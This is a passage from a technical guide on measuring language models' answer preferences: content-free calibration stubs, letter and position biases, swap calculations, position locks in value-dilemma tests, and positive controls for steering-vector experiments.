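But "N/A" is not always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) examines tasks in which a model judges whether one text follows from another. When "N/A" replaces both texts, they match, so the model favours "entailment", and subtracting that preference adds a bias. The paper also compares several methods that rest on different assumptions.

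| Correction | Estimate of the prior preference | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-conditional mutual information | Each answer's probability after a stub | The stub is neutral, and wordings share a concept's probability in the same proportions after the question |
| Contextual calibration | Label probabilities on fillers such as "N/A" | The filler favours no label |
| Domain-context calibration | Average over strings of random words from the task's texts | Random words favour no label |
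| Prototypical calibration | Clusters in the scores of unlabelled items | Each label forms a distinct cluster |
| Batch calibration | Each label's average score over real items | The average reflects bias and not the mix of items |

Random words also failed on the two-text task, and the clusters were sometimes unstable. Zhou and colleagues' batch calibration had the best average accuracy over 13 classification tasks on two of Google's PaLM 2 models. But it subtracts real imbalances along with bias, so if three quarters of the reviews are favourable, it will remove part of the correct signal.

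Subtracting the batch average is also unsuitable for measuring a shift. If the researcher recalculates the average with the vector switched on, the subtraction removes the vector's average effect along with any bias. If she uses the unsteered average for both runs, it cancels when she compares them, and the measured shift is the same as without the subtraction.

### When the correction helps and when it harms

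The early results favoured correction. Holtzman and colleagues compared scoring rules on 16 sets of questions without training the models on them. For every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the mutual-information score was best or tied for best on at least 62.5% of the sets. It raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on the science questions of OpenBookQA, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC-Easy, another set of science questions. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the right answers in ARC-Easy are often stock phrases. If so, a high probability after the stub helps identify the right answer, and dividing by it discards that information.

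Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the correction always improved accuracy when the prompt did not list the options, but generally lowered the accuracy of their strongest models when it did. Those models already put nearly all their probability on the listed options, so there was little competition from other strings to remove. The division also penalises answers that are right for many different questions. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend listing lettered options and leaving the probabilities uncorrected for instruction-tuned models.

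Newer evidence supports a narrower use of the correction. Qian and colleagues compared it with two other rules. It was the best of the three at separating 2-billion-parameter models from chance, winning 66% of pairwise comparisons, but it won only 17% on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Even on the small models, it tracked improvement during training poorly, winning 18% of comparisons. They tested only three larger models and call the differences between scales suggestive.

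In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test by training one model on English texts and another on a Spanish translation of them. The two models should have learned roughly the same information, apart from what was lost in translation. At 1 billion parameters, the English model led by 5.3 points on ARC-Easy under plain scoring. The mutual-information score narrowed the lead only to 4.4 points and lowered the English model's accuracy from 71.6% to 61.2%. When the models wrote their answers freely, the lead disappeared.

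They had more success with paraphrases. Their method, ParaEval, generates about five alternative wordings for every option, right and wrong, and scores each option by its most probable wording. With worked examples in each model's own language, ParaEval reduced the lead from 2.3 points under plain scoring to 0.3. It also narrowed the English–Spanish gap on open models of 70 and 120 billion parameters. Trying several wordings takes more computation than dividing by a stub, but it doesn't require a neutral stub.

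These studies judge a correction by accuracy on unmodified models. Their results are useful for deciding which answer a model favours, but much less useful for measuring a shift, because a fixed preference cancels out of the difference.

### How far the result depends on the stub

Zhao and colleagues tried a range of fillers on two tasks. Without correction, accuracy was 66.5% on film reviews and 48.5% on news topics.

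| Filler | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| "N/A" | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| "abc" | 77.5% | 57.3% |
| "the man." | 79.4% | 62.0% |
| Average of "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string | 79.0% | 66.5% |

Correcting with any of the fillers gave better results than not correcting, but the gains on film reviews ranged from 2.6 to 12.9 points, and a filler that did well on one task could do poorly on the other. Averaging three fillers gave the best or nearly the best results on both tasks, which is a good reason to use several.

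The choice of stub also matters for the mutual-information score. Wiegreffe and colleagues report that the GPT-3 researchers used generic stubs such as "Answer:" and saw improvement on only 5 of 17 datasets. Holtzman and colleagues wrote a stub for each task and saw gains on most of their datasets, but the two groups also used different tasks and compared different rules, which may explain part of the difference.

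Ratios for rare words are the most sensitive to the choice of stub, because a small absolute change in the denominator changes the ratio a lot. In the fishing-rights example, if a slightly different stub gives "justice" 0.008 instead of 0.002, its ratio falls from 2 to 0.5, the same as for "ocean", and the 4-to-1 preference for "justice" disappears. The researcher should write several stubs before seeing any results and report the range of corrected values. If the sign of the corrected value changes between stubs, the test has not established which answer the question favours.

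### A procedure for finding word preferences

Before the main test, the researcher can run these checks on the unmodified model. The table gives the expected pattern with and without a prior preference.

| Check | What to change | No prior preference | Prior preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-free prompt | Replace the passage with several fillers | Log-odds near zero | The same word leads with most fillers |
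| Options without the question | Show only the answers and ask for a choice | Choices near chance | The same answer keeps winning |
| Wrong question | Pair the options with an unrelated question | Choices near chance | The original winner still wins |
| Correct answer removed | Put an irrelevant answer in its place | Choices spread evenly | One wrong answer keeps winning |
| Synonym swap | Replace "ocean" with "sea" | Log-odds barely change | Log-odds change considerably |

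Scoring the answers without the question can show that a model's accuracy may reflect a preference for one answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, Holtzman and colleagues scored "yes" and "no" after a stub alone, so each model gave the same answer to every question. Two sizes of GPT-3 scored 62.2% this way and the other two scored 37.8%, which means the two pairs preferred opposite answers. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 62.2% with the stub alone and 61.1% with the passages and questions restored. Its accuracy was therefore no evidence that it had used the passages, and a preference measured on one size of model could not be assumed to hold for another.

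In *Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models*, Shen and Kejriwal (2022) had already applied the checks with a wrong question or a missing answer to RoBERTa, a smaller model from 2019. They trained it further on each benchmark before testing it. When they paired the options with another item's question, RoBERTa should have picked the formerly correct option no more often than chance. It picked that option 72% of the time on PIQA (chance is 50%), 61% on HellaSwag (chance is 25%) and 40% on SocialIQA (chance is 33%).

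Such a result shows that the options themselves influence the choice, but not that the model favours particular words. HellaSwag's wrong endings are machine-written and often odd in themselves, as Holtzman and colleagues noticed, and RoBERTa may have learned from its training to spot them. A test that uses the same two words on every item, such as "ocean" and "justice", is easier to interpret because the options contain no such clues about the item.

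Removing the correct answer can make relevance look like a preference. Shen and Kejriwal replaced it with the correct answer to a different question, and RoBERTa tended to choose one of the original wrong answers. Those answers were still on the question's topic and the replacement was not, so relevance could explain the choice without any prior preference. The researcher can separate the two explanations by giving the same wrong answers with many different questions. A preference for a word should persist even as its relevance changes.

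Synonym swaps measure preferences between wordings directly. When Janeiro and colleagues replaced only the correct answers to science questions with their best-scoring paraphrases, accuracy rose by about 8 points for the 1-billion-parameter model and about 14 points for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models. Their introduction gives a smaller range, 5 to 8 points. When they replaced only the wrong answers, accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points. These figures are closer to the largest effect rewording can have than to a typical one, because choosing the best paraphrase can only raise an option's score. The models tended to prefer short, standard phrases, such as "speed of movement" over "the rate of the motion".

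Before running her own test, the researcher should fix a short list of synonyms for each answer and reword both answers. She can add the synonyms' probabilities to estimate the concept's total, as with the three calm words, or follow ParaEval and take the highest. Either way, she should also check each word separately. If a vector raises the probability of "ocean" but leaves "sea", "waves" and "marine" unchanged, it has probably promoted one word rather than the concept.

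### The content-free prompt under the intervention

Measuring a preference only on the unmodified model cannot show whether the intervention changed it. Suppose a researcher adds an "ocean" vector to find out whether it makes the model treat the sea as the subject of its input. The table compares two possible vectors. Each cell gives the probabilities of "ocean" and "justice", with the log-odds for "ocean" in brackets.

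| | After the passage | After the stub | Corrected log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 0.020, 0.004 (1.61) | 0.040, 0.002 (3.00) | −1.39 |
| Vector A | 0.060, 0.004 (2.71) | 0.120, 0.002 (4.09) | −1.39 |
| Vector B | 0.060, 0.004 (2.71) | 0.040, 0.002 (3.00) | −0.29 |

After the passage, the two vectors give identical results: each triples the probability of "ocean", a shift of 1.10 nats. The stub tells them apart. Vector A triples "ocean" there too, where there is no passage to read, so the test has shown only that it promotes the word. Vector B has no effect after the stub, so its effect depends on the passage. The quantity to report is the difference between the shifts:

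**corrected shift = shift after the passage − shift after the stub**

It is zero for vector A and 1.10 nats for vector B. If the researcher had run the stub only once, without a vector, and subtracted the same 3.00 from every run, both vectors would have appeared to move the corrected log-odds from −1.39 to −0.29.

Choosing a stub is harder here than in an ordinary accuracy test, because the stub must be neutral about the property as well as the words. "Right now I feel" would be a bad stub for the "calm" vector. A calmer model should complete it with "calm" more often, so subtracting that rise would remove the effect she is looking for. A better stub, such as "The next word on the list is", can be followed by the word but has nothing to do with the model's state. If the vector raises "calm" relative to "tense" as much after this stub as after the real question, the test gives her no evidence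 that the vector does more than promote the word. The vector may still have made the model calmer, but she will need a different test to find out.

The researcher must also add the vector the same number of times in both prompts. If she adds it at every token position, a long passage receives it many more times than a four-word stub, and the shifts may differ for that reason alone. She can avoid this by padding the stub with filler to the length of the passage, or by adding the vector only at the final position in both prompts.

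Subtraction adds the noise of the stub to the noise of the question. If the shift after five different stubs ranges from 0.6 to 1.6 nats, a corrected shift of 0.3 could easily come from the choice of stub. The calculation also assumes that a word preference adds the same amount to the log-odds after both prompts, which is least likely to hold at high steering strengths. The studies that introduced these corrections tested them on unmodified models, so she should try the procedure on a vector that she knows only promotes a word. She can make one by adding a constant to the logit for "ocean" just before the softmax. This raises the log-odds by the same amount in every prompt, so the corrected shift should be exactly zero.

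## Measuring preferences for option letters and positions

A model may favour the letter B or the second position in a list, just as it may favour the word "ocean". If the "calm" test always lists "calm" as option A, a preference for A is scored as a preference for "calm" on every item. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means presenting each item with its options in every order or under every label so that these preferences average out. But if researchers look only at the average, a model that chooses only by letter or position can appear undecided between the answers.

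### Letter preference and position preference

Option A comes first in an ordinary lettered question, so a model that keeps choosing A may favour either the letter or the first position. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these preferences in 20 models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They first moved the correct answer to the same position in every MMLU question. The 30-billion-parameter Llama scored 68.2% when the correct answer was always A, 54.1% when it was always B, 50.1% for C and 41.2% for D.

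They measured this imbalance through recall, the share of questions with a given correct letter that the model gets right. The standard deviation of recall across letters is zero if the model does equally well on every letter, and it would be about 10 points for the four Llama scores above. Counting how often the model picks each letter is less reliable, because the count also depends on how often each letter is correct.

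Zheng and colleagues then changed the prompt in two ways. In one version they shuffled the letters, so that the options might read B, D, A, C from top to bottom and a letter no longer went with a fixed place. In the other they removed the letters, and the model had to give the text of its answer. These are the results for GPT-3.5:

| Prompt | MMLU imbalance | MMLU accuracy | ARC-Challenge imbalance | ARC-Challenge accuracy |
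|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Shuffled letters | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| No letters | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

Shuffling barely changed the imbalance, while removing the letters almost eliminated it. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a preference for the letters themselves was the main cause, but removing the letters also changed what the model had to write, so the comparison does not isolate the letters' effect. The pattern also had exceptions. Without letters, the 30-billion-parameter Llama still favoured certain positions, and two Llama 2 models became slightly more imbalanced on two of the three benchmarks.

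A newer paper, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), concludes that the bias depends mainly on position and only secondarily on the label. It gave models the answer options to Ukrainian law questions without the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the last option 45.0% of the time and the first 7.7%, while GPT-5.6 chose almost evenly. Replacing the Latin letters with Cyrillic letters or digits hardly changed how often Sonnet picked the first option (9.2%, 9.8% and 9.0%), but it did change how often Sonnet picked the last (41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0%).

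Replacing A and B with 1 and 2 doesn't remove a preference for the first label, because A and 1 both come first in a familiar sequence. Labelling the options in reverse order is a better test. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reversed the numbering in long lists of candidates, and most models still favoured candidates near the top. In long lists, position therefore seems to matter more than number. A researcher running a two-option test on a particular model still has to measure both.

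### How strong the preferences are in current models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested newer models by moving the correct answer among the four positions and measuring the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions. When models answered MMLU questions directly, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 12.1 for Qwen3-235B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Step-by-step prompting reduced the first three gaps to 5.1, 2.7 and 1.5 points and left GPT-5.2's unchanged. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to model size, but the direct-answer gap was larger for Qwen3-235B than for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 (6.6 points).

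A small gap in English doesn't guarantee a small gap in other languages. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese. Each letter also always appeared in the same position in this design, so the results can't distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a position.

These figures probably understate the problem for a question such as "calm or tense?", which has no correct answer. A model that can identify a correct answer is likely to choose it wherever it appears. *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options* (Choi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3-8B's preference for D and Bloomz's preference for A were stronger on questions they got wrong. Without a correct answer, the choice may depend on little besides the options' letters and positions.

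Some recent models do show strong order effects on judgement tasks, which often have no clear answer. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) reversed the order of rating labels and found that between 8.5% and 19.5% of predictions changed, depending on the model. *BayesJudge* (2026) had models compare pairs of texts in both orders. Among pairs where the model picked the same position both times, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second position 794 times and the first once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more even, picking the second 68 times and the first 38 times.

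Worked examples in the prompt can create a preference that the model did not have. In the study by Li and colleagues, adding five examples raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) demonstrated the effect in *ABCD* using questions and options made of random words, with one option arbitrarily designated "correct". Some of their 13 open models scored above 95% when the correct option had the same position in the examples as in the test question. Researchers who use examples should therefore balance the examples' correct answers across letters.

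Nowak and colleagues recommend labelling every option with the same dash and asking for the full text of the answer. With this format, several models scored near the 25% expected by chance on the nonsense questions, although others still scored around 50%. Dashes remove letter preferences, but models can still prefer an option because of its position, and scoring the text brings back preferences for certain words. For a two-option test, it is usually simpler to keep the letters and measure the preference.

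### The swap calculation

Suppose the log-odds for "calm" over "tense" are +0.6 when "calm" is option A and −0.2 when it is option B. Let *c* be the preference for the content "calm" and *a* the preference for option A. When "calm" is A, both push towards it. When "calm" is B, the preference for A pushes towards "tense":

**c + a = 0.6**

**c − a = −0.2**

Adding the two equations cancels *a*, and subtracting them cancels *c*:

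**c = (0.6 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.2**

**a = (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4**

Half the sum is the content preference, which would give "calm" a probability of 55% if the model had no preference between A and B. Half the difference is the preference for A, which is twice as strong as the content preference. Testing only the first order would have given 65% for "calm", and testing only the second would have given 45%.

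Zheng and colleagues' correction method, PriDe, extends this calculation to any number of options. It rotates the options until each has appeared once under every letter, then averages the log probability of each letter over the rotations. Each option's content adds equally to every letter's average, so the averages differ only by the preference for letters. In the two-option example, the log-odds of A over B are +0.6 in one order and +0.2 in the other, and their average is again 0.4.

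PriDe saves computation by rotating the options on only a small sample of items, such as 5%. It averages the preferences across that sample and divides the letter probabilities on the remaining items by them. This works if the preference is much the same on every item. Zheng and colleagues found that the preference transferred reasonably well between subjects, but in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model leaned towards the second-listed statement by 3.6 percentage points in one set of comparisons and showed almost no lean in another. With a few dozen items, swapping the options takes so little computation that the researcher can do it for every item.

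### Testing whether the preferences add

The swap calculation assumes that content and option preferences add in log-odds. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same assumption for models that judge pairs of responses. It sets the log-odds of preferring one response equal to the difference between the two responses' scores, plus or minus a constant for their order. Statisticians have used this form for paired comparisons since 1977.

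Two measurements always fit two unknowns, so swapping the options cannot show whether the assumption is wrong. One way to test it is to offer the same text under both letters. When both options are "calm", content cannot favour either, so if the assumption holds, the log-odds of A over B should be close to the 0.4 found by swapping.

In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) ran both checks on three models that scored pairs of responses from −2 to +2, with positive scores favouring response A. Swapping the responses showed that Nemotron-30B had a bias of +0.89 towards the first response. When it compared each of 4,000 responses with itself, its average score was +0.92, so the two checks agreed. When the responses differed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B both had a bias of −0.33, towards the second response, but they called at least 95% of the identical pairs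 a tie. Comparing identical options can therefore fail to reveal a preference if the model can answer "tie", which a forced-choice test should not allow.

Another test also lists the options with B before A, which separates a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. In this invented example, the content preference is 0.2, the preference for the letter A is 0.1 and the preference for the first position is 0.3. The cells show the log-odds for "calm".

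| | "calm" labelled A | "calm" labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| "calm" listed first | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "calm" listed second | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The content preference is the average of all four cells, 0.2. The letter preference is half the difference between the column averages (0.3 and 0.1), or 0.1. The position preference is half the difference between the row averages (0.5 and −0.1), or 0.3. The ordinary swap uses only the top left and bottom right cells, so its 0.4 is the sum of the letter and position preferences.

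With four measurements and only three unknowns, the researcher can also check whether the letter and position preferences add. If they do, each diagonal pair has the same total, here 0.4. A clear difference between the totals means that letter and position interact. However, lists labelled B then A are unusual, and Zheng and colleagues saw accuracy fall by three to four points when they shuffled the letters. Reversed labels are therefore better suited to a diagnostic on some of the items, with ordinary labels kept for the main test.

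### Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds

Cai and colleagues point out that averaging a model's probabilities over the two orders gives a different result from averaging its log-odds. The difference is negligible in the "calm" example, where both averages come to about 55%, but large when the option preference is strong. Suppose a model prefers "calm" by 1 nat and option B by 6 nats. "Calm" then has log-odds of +7 as option B and −5 as option A, or probabilities of 99.9% and 0.7%. The average probability is 50.3%, which looks like indifference, but the average log-odds are 1 nat, which corresponds to a probability of 73%.

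Sampling answers would not fix the problem with the average. With 20 draws in each order, this model would answer B all 40 times in about 86% of experiments. The researcher could not tell from those answers whether the model had a content preference, and would need the probabilities.

This compression can also create false differences between groups of items. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined whether models favour their own text. Llama 3.1 70B appeared to choose its own product descriptions less often than those of other models, by 0.195. But option order determined the result in 72% of the comparisons that involved its own descriptions and only 26% of the others, which pulled the score for its own descriptions closer to one half. Among comparisons with the same result in both orders, the difference was +0.019.

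### The position-lock study

In the extreme case, called a position lock, a model returns the same letter or position even when the content behind it changes. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) studied how position locks affect tests of models' values. They wrote 18 dilemmas, each a choice between two defensible options, such as honesty and diplomacy. Nine models answered each dilemma 40 times in Korean with a single letter. One option in each dilemma, here called the target, was labeled A in half of the draws and B in the other half.

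Won and colleagues summarised the answers with a concentration index:

**index = average over dilemmas of 2 × |share choosing the target − 0.5|**

The index is 1 if a model always makes the same choice on each dilemma and 0 if it splits every dilemma evenly. A consistent preference for one letter can produce a low value, which researchers often read as a lack of commitment. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B on 20 of 20 draws in both orders. The target was B in only one of those orders, so the model's average rate of choosing it was exactly 0.50. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options moved and chose the target 93% of the time.

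To detect such cases, Won and colleagues counted a dilemma as locked if the model's majority letter was the same in both orders.

| Model | Concentration index | Locked dilemmas (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 |
| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 |
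| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 |

Won and colleagues caution against treating the correlation of −0.986 between the two columns as a discovery. A fully locked dilemma has a target share of 0.5 and adds nothing to the index, so more locks almost guarantee a lower index. The split within each model is more informative. Opus had an index of 0.17 on its 11 locked dilemmas and 0.62 on the other seven, while Sonnet had 0.09 on its locked dilemmas and 0.87 on the others. The higher figures describe only the dilemmas where the letter followed the content and are not estimates of what the model would have chosen on the locked ones.

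The direction of a disagreement between models is the result least affected by these preferences. A model locked onto a letter or position scores near 0.5, so it cannot clearly favor the opposite option from another model. Won and colleagues counted only cases where both models were more than 0.1 away from 0.5, and still found that Grok-3 and GPT-5.5 made opposite choices on ten dilemmas.

### How the route to the model changed the result

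The three models with the lowest indices had answered through client software, which can add its own system prompt and restrict reasoning. Won and colleagues tested them again through the provider's raw API and then with reasoning enabled.

| Model | Measure | Client software | Raw API | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Index | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| | Share of dilemmas locked | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
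| Claude Sonnet 5 | Index | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| | Share of dilemmas locked | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Index | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |
| | Share of dilemmas locked | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |

DeepSeek has no middle result because it returned empty answers without a reasoning budget. For the two Claude models, the index rose when the client changed, before anyone enabled reasoning. Enabling reasoning reduced the locks further but did not raise the index again. Even with reasoning enabled, Opus reasoned on only 127 of 720 draws.

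A separate test on Claude Opus 5, with English prompts, also suggests that reasoning is not always what prevents a lock. Raising the effort setting increased the share of draws with reasoning from zero to 21.8%, but the model locked on at most one dilemma at each setting. Locks also occur in newer models. In a batch with Korean prompts and maximum effort, Opus 5 locked on three dilemmas and three other Claude models locked on four each.

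The system prompt had a clearer effect. Opus refused to pick a letter on 10.3% of draws through the raw API and never refused through the client. Adding a generic agent-style system prompt to the raw API eliminated the refusals and changed the choices of both Opus and Sonnet. It did not reproduce the client's results, so the cause of the difference between the client and the raw API remains unknown.

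Won and colleagues claim only that the low figures could not be read as the models' values, not that the reasoning-enabled figures are the true ones. They did not test all nine models through matching routes, so differences between providers partly reflect differences between clients. The models are a convenience sample, and Won and colleagues wrote the 18 dilemmas themselves rather than using a validated scale. A lock in one set-up also predicts little about another. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, locked on every dilemma here but had only a mild preference when it judged pairs of texts for *BayesJudge*.

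### What an indifferent model would show

A model with no preference for content or letter will sometimes look locked by chance. With 20 draws in each order, it splits them exactly 10 to 10 with probability 0.176. The remaining 0.824 divides equally between a majority for A and a majority for B, or 0.412 each. The same letter therefore has the majority in both orders with probability

**2 × 0.412² = 0.339**

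A model that is indifferent on every item would appear locked on about 6 of the 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek's 18 locks are far above this floor. Opus's 11 are also above it (p ≈ 0.017), but Sonnet's 9 are not clearly above it (p ≈ 0.12), and Won and colleagues leave Sonnet undecided. The floor doesn't apply to a model with strong content preferences, which should have almost no locks, so even four locks from such a model can be real.

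The concentration index also has a chance level, which Won and colleagues do not calculate. If a model chooses at random in 40 draws, the number of target choices differs from 20 by about 2.5 on average. Dividing by 40 gives 0.063, and doubling that gives an expected index of 0.125. Averaged over 18 dilemmas, the index would have a standard error of about 0.02. DeepSeek's 0.06 is nearly three standard errors below the expected value, so its answers were too regular to be random. DeepSeek chose B on 95% of draws, and a model that did so regardless of content would have an expected index of about 0.05.

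### Figures to report for each order

The average cannot distinguish a locked model from an indifferent one, but the results for each order can.

| Model | Target chosen when it is A | Target chosen when it is B | Average | Letter A chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the target | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Locked on B | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

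For the "calm" test, the researcher should report the log-odds in each order (+0.6 and −0.2), the content preference (0.2) and the preference for A (0.4). She should report these for every item, because a preference for A on half the items and for B on the other half would cancel out in the overall figures. If she can only sample answers, she should report the counts in each order, the share of each letter, and the number of items where the model mostly chose the same letter in both orders. She should compare that last number with the number expected by chance, given how many answers she sampled.

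Counting refusals separately also prevents false locks. Won and colleagues initially used software that treated any A or B in a reply as the answer. On one dilemma, 26 of Haiku's 40 replies were refusals or hedges, and extracting letters from them produced a lock that disappeared under a stricter rule.

She should record the client, system prompt and reasoning setting, and keep them the same with and without the vector. Otherwise a change in one of them could look like an effect of the vector. Once she has measured both orders in both conditions, she can apply the same half-sum and half-difference to the shift between conditions.

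## Checking that the test can register a real change

After swapping the options and comparing the runs, the researcher may find that the "calm" vector barely shifts the content preference. Either the vector did not make the model calmer, or it did and the test could not detect it. To find out which, she needs a positive control (a condition known to change the property) and enough items on which the model's answer has room to change.

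### Assay sensitivity in clinical trials

Drug regulators face the same problem when a trial fails. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US edition of an international guideline, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a new drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug does not work or the trial could not have detected an effective one.

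Trials of the second kind are common. The guideline says that effective drugs for depression, anxiety, angina and other conditions do not consistently beat a placebo, even in well-controlled trials. This is usually because patients on the placebo improve a lot, or because the drug's effect is small or variable.

A trial with three arms can help distinguish a drug that does not work from a trial that could not detect its effect. Some patients get the new drug, some a placebo and some an established drug. If only the established drug beats the placebo, the trial could detect a working drug, so the result counts against the new one. If neither beats the placebo, the trial provides little evidence about the new drug. Likewise, a trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a side effect should ordinarily include a drug that does.

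Studies of language models often lack the third arm, the positive control. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) tested whether the format of a written theory affects the program a model builds from it. It reports a null result for its first hypothesis, but notes that without a positive control this result does not show that the test was sensitive enough to detect an effect.

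### Positive controls for a language model

The "calm" test needs to be run on the same items without the vector, with the vector, and with a positive control. The simplest control is to put a passage that states the answer, such as "You are calm", before the question. If "calm" becomes much more likely, the model can match the content to the right option and the code is scoring the right tokens. A similar passage can check that the model follows relabelled options. A direct instruction, such as "Answer as someone who is completely calm", tests whether the answer changes when the model is told to adopt the state.

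Neither control shows that a calm state produced by a vector would affect the model's answer. A control closer to the intervention also changes the activations, for example with another vector that has already made the model's free writing calmer.

| Positive control | Vector under test | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the answer | Moves the answer | The test can register a change, but the vector may have moved something else |
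| Moves the answer | No clear change | Any effect is probably smaller than the weakest control the test detected |
| No clear change | No clear change | The result is uninformative |
| No clear change | Moves the answer | The vector may have changed only a preference for a word or label |

In a drug trial, a difference between two treatments is itself evidence of assay sensitivity. That rule is weaker here because a vector that only promotes the word "calm" also produces a difference, as the first and last rows show.

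Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used a positive control to defend a null result. He altered the activations of eight open models and asked each whether its computation had changed. None could distinguish these runs from unaltered sham runs better than chance. He then put a model fine-tuned to report such changes through the same pipeline. It classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs correctly, even though the alterations used directions absent from its training. The pipeline could therefore record a correct report if a model gave one.

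A test that passes a control on one model may not work on another. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that Ferrara could score, so its answers could not show whether a run had been altered. But its confidence in those answers differed between altered and sham runs, with an AUC of 0.647.

The control should also push in the direction of the expected effect. If the model already answers "calm" 98% of the time, an instruction to be tense may change the answer greatly, but this doesn't show that the test could register a calmer model. The rest of the set-up should again be the same in all three runs. Under the FDA guideline, past evidence of sensitivity likewise applies only to trials of a similar design.

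### Strong and graded controls

A blunt instruction might shift the log-odds by 8 nats, but a test that detects a shift that large can still miss one of 0.7 nats. Ferrara's fine-tuned model has this limitation, because its perfect score does not show that the pipeline would detect a faint signal. To address small effects, he used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect above a stated size. For the eight models' reports combined, the test bounded the advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points of AUC, but this bound does not cover the confidence attached to the reports.

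Graded controls show how the test responds to smaller changes. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave models trivia questions with a note endorsing a wrong answer, and varied only how authoritative the source sounded. In all five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a "verified" source changed the most, although the two intermediate wordings did not always rank in the expected order. For the "calm" test, the instructions could ask the model to answer as someone "slightly calmer than usual", then "calm", then "completely calm".

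The researcher can also build a control of exactly known size by adding 0.25, 0.5 or 1 nat to the logit of whichever answer stands for "calm". The smallest addition she reliably detects shows how small an effect her scoring and statistics can pick up. Because she changes the answer's logit directly, this control provides no evidence that calmness would influence the answer.

Kumar and Chopra report a null result that needs a positive control. The verified-source note flipped 45–88% of previously correct answers in seven models but only 0.6% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. They treat the difference as real because the same template worked on the other seven. That is reasonable evidence that the template is sound, but only a positive control run on Gemini itself could show that the test would have detected deference to a source in its answers. They also could not parse about 23% of Gemini's replies.

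Controls can be easier to detect than the effects they stand for. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines rules for accepting simplified descriptions of physical systems. One pair of rules accepted all 24 correct simplifications when the researchers supplied them, but only 17 of 24 when a program estimated them from data. A test also needs controls that it should reject, because a test that always reports a change would pass every positive control. In 124 of 129 chaotic systems in the same paper, a common rule, which requires a simplified description to predict its own future, accepted a description that turned every state into zero.

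### Ceilings and floors

The FDA guideline lists patients who improve on their own as one cause of poor sensitivity, because they leave no room for the drug to help. A strong preference for "calm" makes a forced-choice test less sensitive in the same way. The table shows how a shift of 1 nat in either direction changes the probability of "calm".

| Baseline log-odds | Baseline probability | After −1 nat | After +1 nat |
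|---|---|---|---|
| +4.0 | 0.982 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| +0.2 | 0.550 | 0.310 | 0.769 |
| −4.0 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.047 |

If the baseline log-odds of "calm" over "tense" are +4, raising them by 1 nat increases the probability of "calm" by about 1 percentage point. At a baseline of +0.2, the same shift adds about 22 points. Lowering the log-odds by 1 nat leaves "calm" far ahead at a baseline of +4 but makes "tense" the top choice at +0.2.

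The top choice is the right measure of what the model will decide. Probabilities are easy to interpret, but their average change depends on the items' baseline probabilities, so the same vector will look stronger on items where the options start out about equally likely than on items where the probability is already near 1.

Log-odds avoid this problem but require access to the model's probabilities, because a handful of sampled answers cannot distinguish a probability of 0.982 from one of 0.993. A few items with extreme log-odds can dominate the average shift, so the researcher should look at the spread of shifts as well as the mean. She should report log-odds to show the size of the effect, and probabilities or top choices to show whether it matters for the model's behavior.

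### Unequal preferences among equally valid numbers

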